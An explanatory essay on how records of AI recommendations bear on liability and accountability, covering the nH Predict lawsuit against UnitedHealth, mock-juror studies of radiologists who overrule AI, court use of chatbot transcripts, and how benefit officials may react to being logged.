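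The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to produce some of this evidence. The company must hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators, and of medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The documents must go back to November 2017 so the plaintiffs can look for changes after the company started using nH Predict for these patients in July 2019. The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents about the program, but not the source code. The order came more than two years after the plaintiffs sued.

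The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Most of the original claims have failed, but the plaintiffs can still argue that the company broke its contracts, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denied the main allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified a class, meaning a group on whose behalf the plaintiffs could sue.

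In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to others, and Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September.

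The 90 percent error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint and describes only denials that patients appealed. The complaint also alleges that about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. The other 9,980 denials might contain many errors or few, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

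### Jurors and radiologists who disagree with AI

Nobody knows yet how a jury would treat UnitedHealth, but researchers have tested how people judge a doctor who overrules AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented lawsuits. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 about one who missed a cancer.

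The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions. In one, the radiologist used no AI. In the others, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants learned how often the AI was wrong. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
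|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of the scans it calls clear are not | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, a correct AI alarm raised the share of people who blamed the radiologist by 16.6 percentage points compared with no AI. Learning that half the alarms were false removed this effect, but in the cancer case the same information lowered the share by only 5.6 points. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right until told otherwise. A log should therefore link each output to the model version's measured error rates, so that a jury can judge whether disagreeing with the output was reasonable.

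These participants read short descriptions online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

The way the radiologist worked also affected the verdicts. In a follow-up study, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist rejected the alarm. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the alarm, and in the other read it first without AI and then again with it (AJMC, 2026). About 75 percent of jurors found the radiologist at fault after the single reading, compared with 53 percent after two readings, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so jurors apparently gave credit for forming an independent opinion. A hospital could prove that the radiologist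 had done so only if its log had saved the first reading before the AI's result appeared.

People also judge doctors by whether they follow AI advice on treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated and extended an experiment from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Participants read about a cancer patient whom a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy had harmed. They rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The ratings from 1,202 US adults were:

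| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The same dose scored 0.42 points lower when the doctor had gone against the AI. The difference is modest, and all four averages were on the favourable side of the scale. German adults showed a similar difference for the standard dose but no clear one for the nonstandard dose. Among 248 German physicians, there was a clear difference only for the nonstandard dose. The physicians' result matters because German courts usually rely on medical experts where American courts use juries.

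### Following the AI, or not keeping its output

A doctor who worries about lawsuits may decide it is safest to follow every alarm. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 alarms and is right about 98 of them. Those 98 patients avoid unnecessary tests and have no reason to sue. The other two may sue, and their lawyers can use the AI's alarm as evidence. If the radiologist had followed all 100 alarms, 98 patients would have had unnecessary tests, but the legal risk would probably have been lower.

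A hospital might instead try not to keep the AI's output. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors find it hard to excuse the radiologist who missed it. A saved AI mark points out the abnormality very effectively. Axon wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches" over police drafts because of the same concern.

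This problem is older than current AI. Earlier software, known as computer-aided detection, marked suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists. A clinic could archive those marks with the images or show them during the reading and then discard them. If the marks were discarded and the radiologist missed a cancer, nobody could later tell whether the radiologist had overruled a correct mark or the software had missed the cancer too. It would take a survey of clinics' retention policies to establish how many discarded the marks and whether they did so for fear of lawsuits. With newer AI, some institutions keep permanent records of its findings on the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

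Bernstein's results suggest that discarding the AI's output isn't clearly in the radiologist's interest. In the brain-bleed case, 56.3 percent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. When the AI's error rates were disclosed, 34 percent did so if the AI had also missed the bleed and 48.8 percent if it had found it, though the second figure did not differ significantly from the result without AI. In the cancer case, an alarm counted against the radiologist even when the error rate was disclosed. The results would probably also be less favourable to the radiologist if the tool rarely raised false alarms.

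Deleting a model's output once a lawsuit is likely is far riskier than never storing it. US federal courts can act against a party that loses electronic information it should have kept for litigation. *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a guide from the law firm Katten, advises preserving relevant AI prompts and outputs once the duty to keep evidence begins. That duty does not generally require a hospital to create records for disputes nobody expects. A law can close this gap by requiring outputs to be kept from the start, as California's does for police drafts.

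### AI records as evidence in court

Courts have begun using AI records to judge how carefully people worked. In an article on Mondaq, Blake, Cassels & Graydon (2026) describes the English High Court case *Cork v Smith*, in which a law firm sent the court a letter relying on a statutory provision that did not exist as quoted. When the court asked for an explanation, the firm produced the lawyer's chat transcripts. They showed that the chatbot had generated the false wording, but that its output also included a warning to check the wording against the statute.

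Without the transcripts, the lawyer could have blamed the software alone for the mistake. The court treated the ignored warning as evidence of a lack of care and referred the lawyer to the professional regulator. However, the record helped the firm, because the court praised its openness and did not start contempt proceedings.

AI records can also show what someone intended. In *Fortis Advisors v Krafton*, a Delaware court considered a chief executive's long conversations with a chatbot about how to avoid a payment the company might owe under a contract. According to the same article, the court in effect treated the conversations as evidence of bad faith. A log of only the final business decision would not have included this evidence.

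It is less clear how far courts will make people disclose unfinished work. In *Conservation Law Foundation v Shell*, an expert witness for the environmental group said she had used AI only to narrow down the documents she would read. On 18 May 2026, a magistrate judge decided that selecting documents was part of her method, so the other side could ask about it. The law firm's article says the judge ordered disclosure of all her prompts, while National Law Review describes an order to search for certain prompts and reports that the court suspended it while considering an objection. Lawyers should therefore not treat the order as a settled rule.

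The judge's reasoning would matter for benefit decisions too. If software chooses which medical letters an official reads, that choice may influence the outcome more than any sentence in the software's draft. An agency that logs the draft but not the choice of letters would have no record of that influence.

### How staff may respond to being logged

Official 218 might reasonably ask who else will read the log. An auditor needs the recorded times to examine a disputed claim, but a manager can also use them to see how quickly each official works. If an official averages eleven minutes a claim and colleagues average six, the manager may see a slow worker, even if only that official reads the medical evidence. Officials who expect this comparison have a reason to stop reading sooner. An agency can reduce the risk by keeping individual times out of routine performance reports and recording everyone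 who looks them up.

Staff may also make changes to protect themselves. The clinician at Irvine who wrote "low suspicion for lupus" for legal reasons already did this in ordinary medical notes. If officials know that unchanged drafts attract attention, they may replace "cannot walk" with "appears unable to walk" in every letter. That would fill the log with edits and make the letters less clear.

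Targets for overrides would cause worse problems. Officials would have to overturn correct recommendations to meet a minimum whenever the model was wrong less often than the target, and let errors through to stay under a maximum whenever it was wrong more often. Managers should use the override rate to decide which cases to examine, not to appraise staff.

Officials may also stop writing down their doubts. A note such as "I don't believe the claimant's account, but check the consultant's letter" could look terrible in a newspaper, even if the official then checked the letter and awarded the benefit. If officials expect every note to become public, they will probably discuss such doubts by phone, and the log will contain less of their reasoning. One compromise is to let officials keep private working notes for a short time, provided that any note given to the model stays in the log and the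 official states the real reason for the final decision.

These are good reasons to limit who can see a log and what managers may do with it, but weaker reasons for not keeping one. Without a log, official 218 would have had trouble in 2028 proving that the award followed from a letter the model had not received. Careful officials who disagree with the model need the record more than those who always accept its output, because they will have to explain why they disagreed.

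### Who can see the log

The claimant may need the log just as much, but usually has less access to it. A supervisor can open it immediately, and a regulator can often demand it. In the United States, someone who sues can request relevant records through discovery, in which the parties obtain evidence from each other. Katten's guide explains that courts generally treat AI prompts and outputs like other electronic information, and that ordinary business use by non-lawyers will probably have no special protection. Prompts that lawyers write for a case may be protected, but the protection can lapse if the lawyers rely on the results in court.

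Discovery is slow and expensive, as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs have found. It is also of little use to someone who doesn't know that a model was involved or can't afford a lawyer. Most people would benefit more from a decision letter that briefly states what the software recommended, what the official decided and why.

If the claimant disputes the decision, the agency could provide the model's original draft, the inputs and the changes, with other people's personal data removed. It could identify the official by number at this stage and give the name to a tribunal if the official's conduct is in question. The claimant should also be able to see the official's workload and targets on the day of the decision, because otherwise the only explanation available may be which official handled the case.
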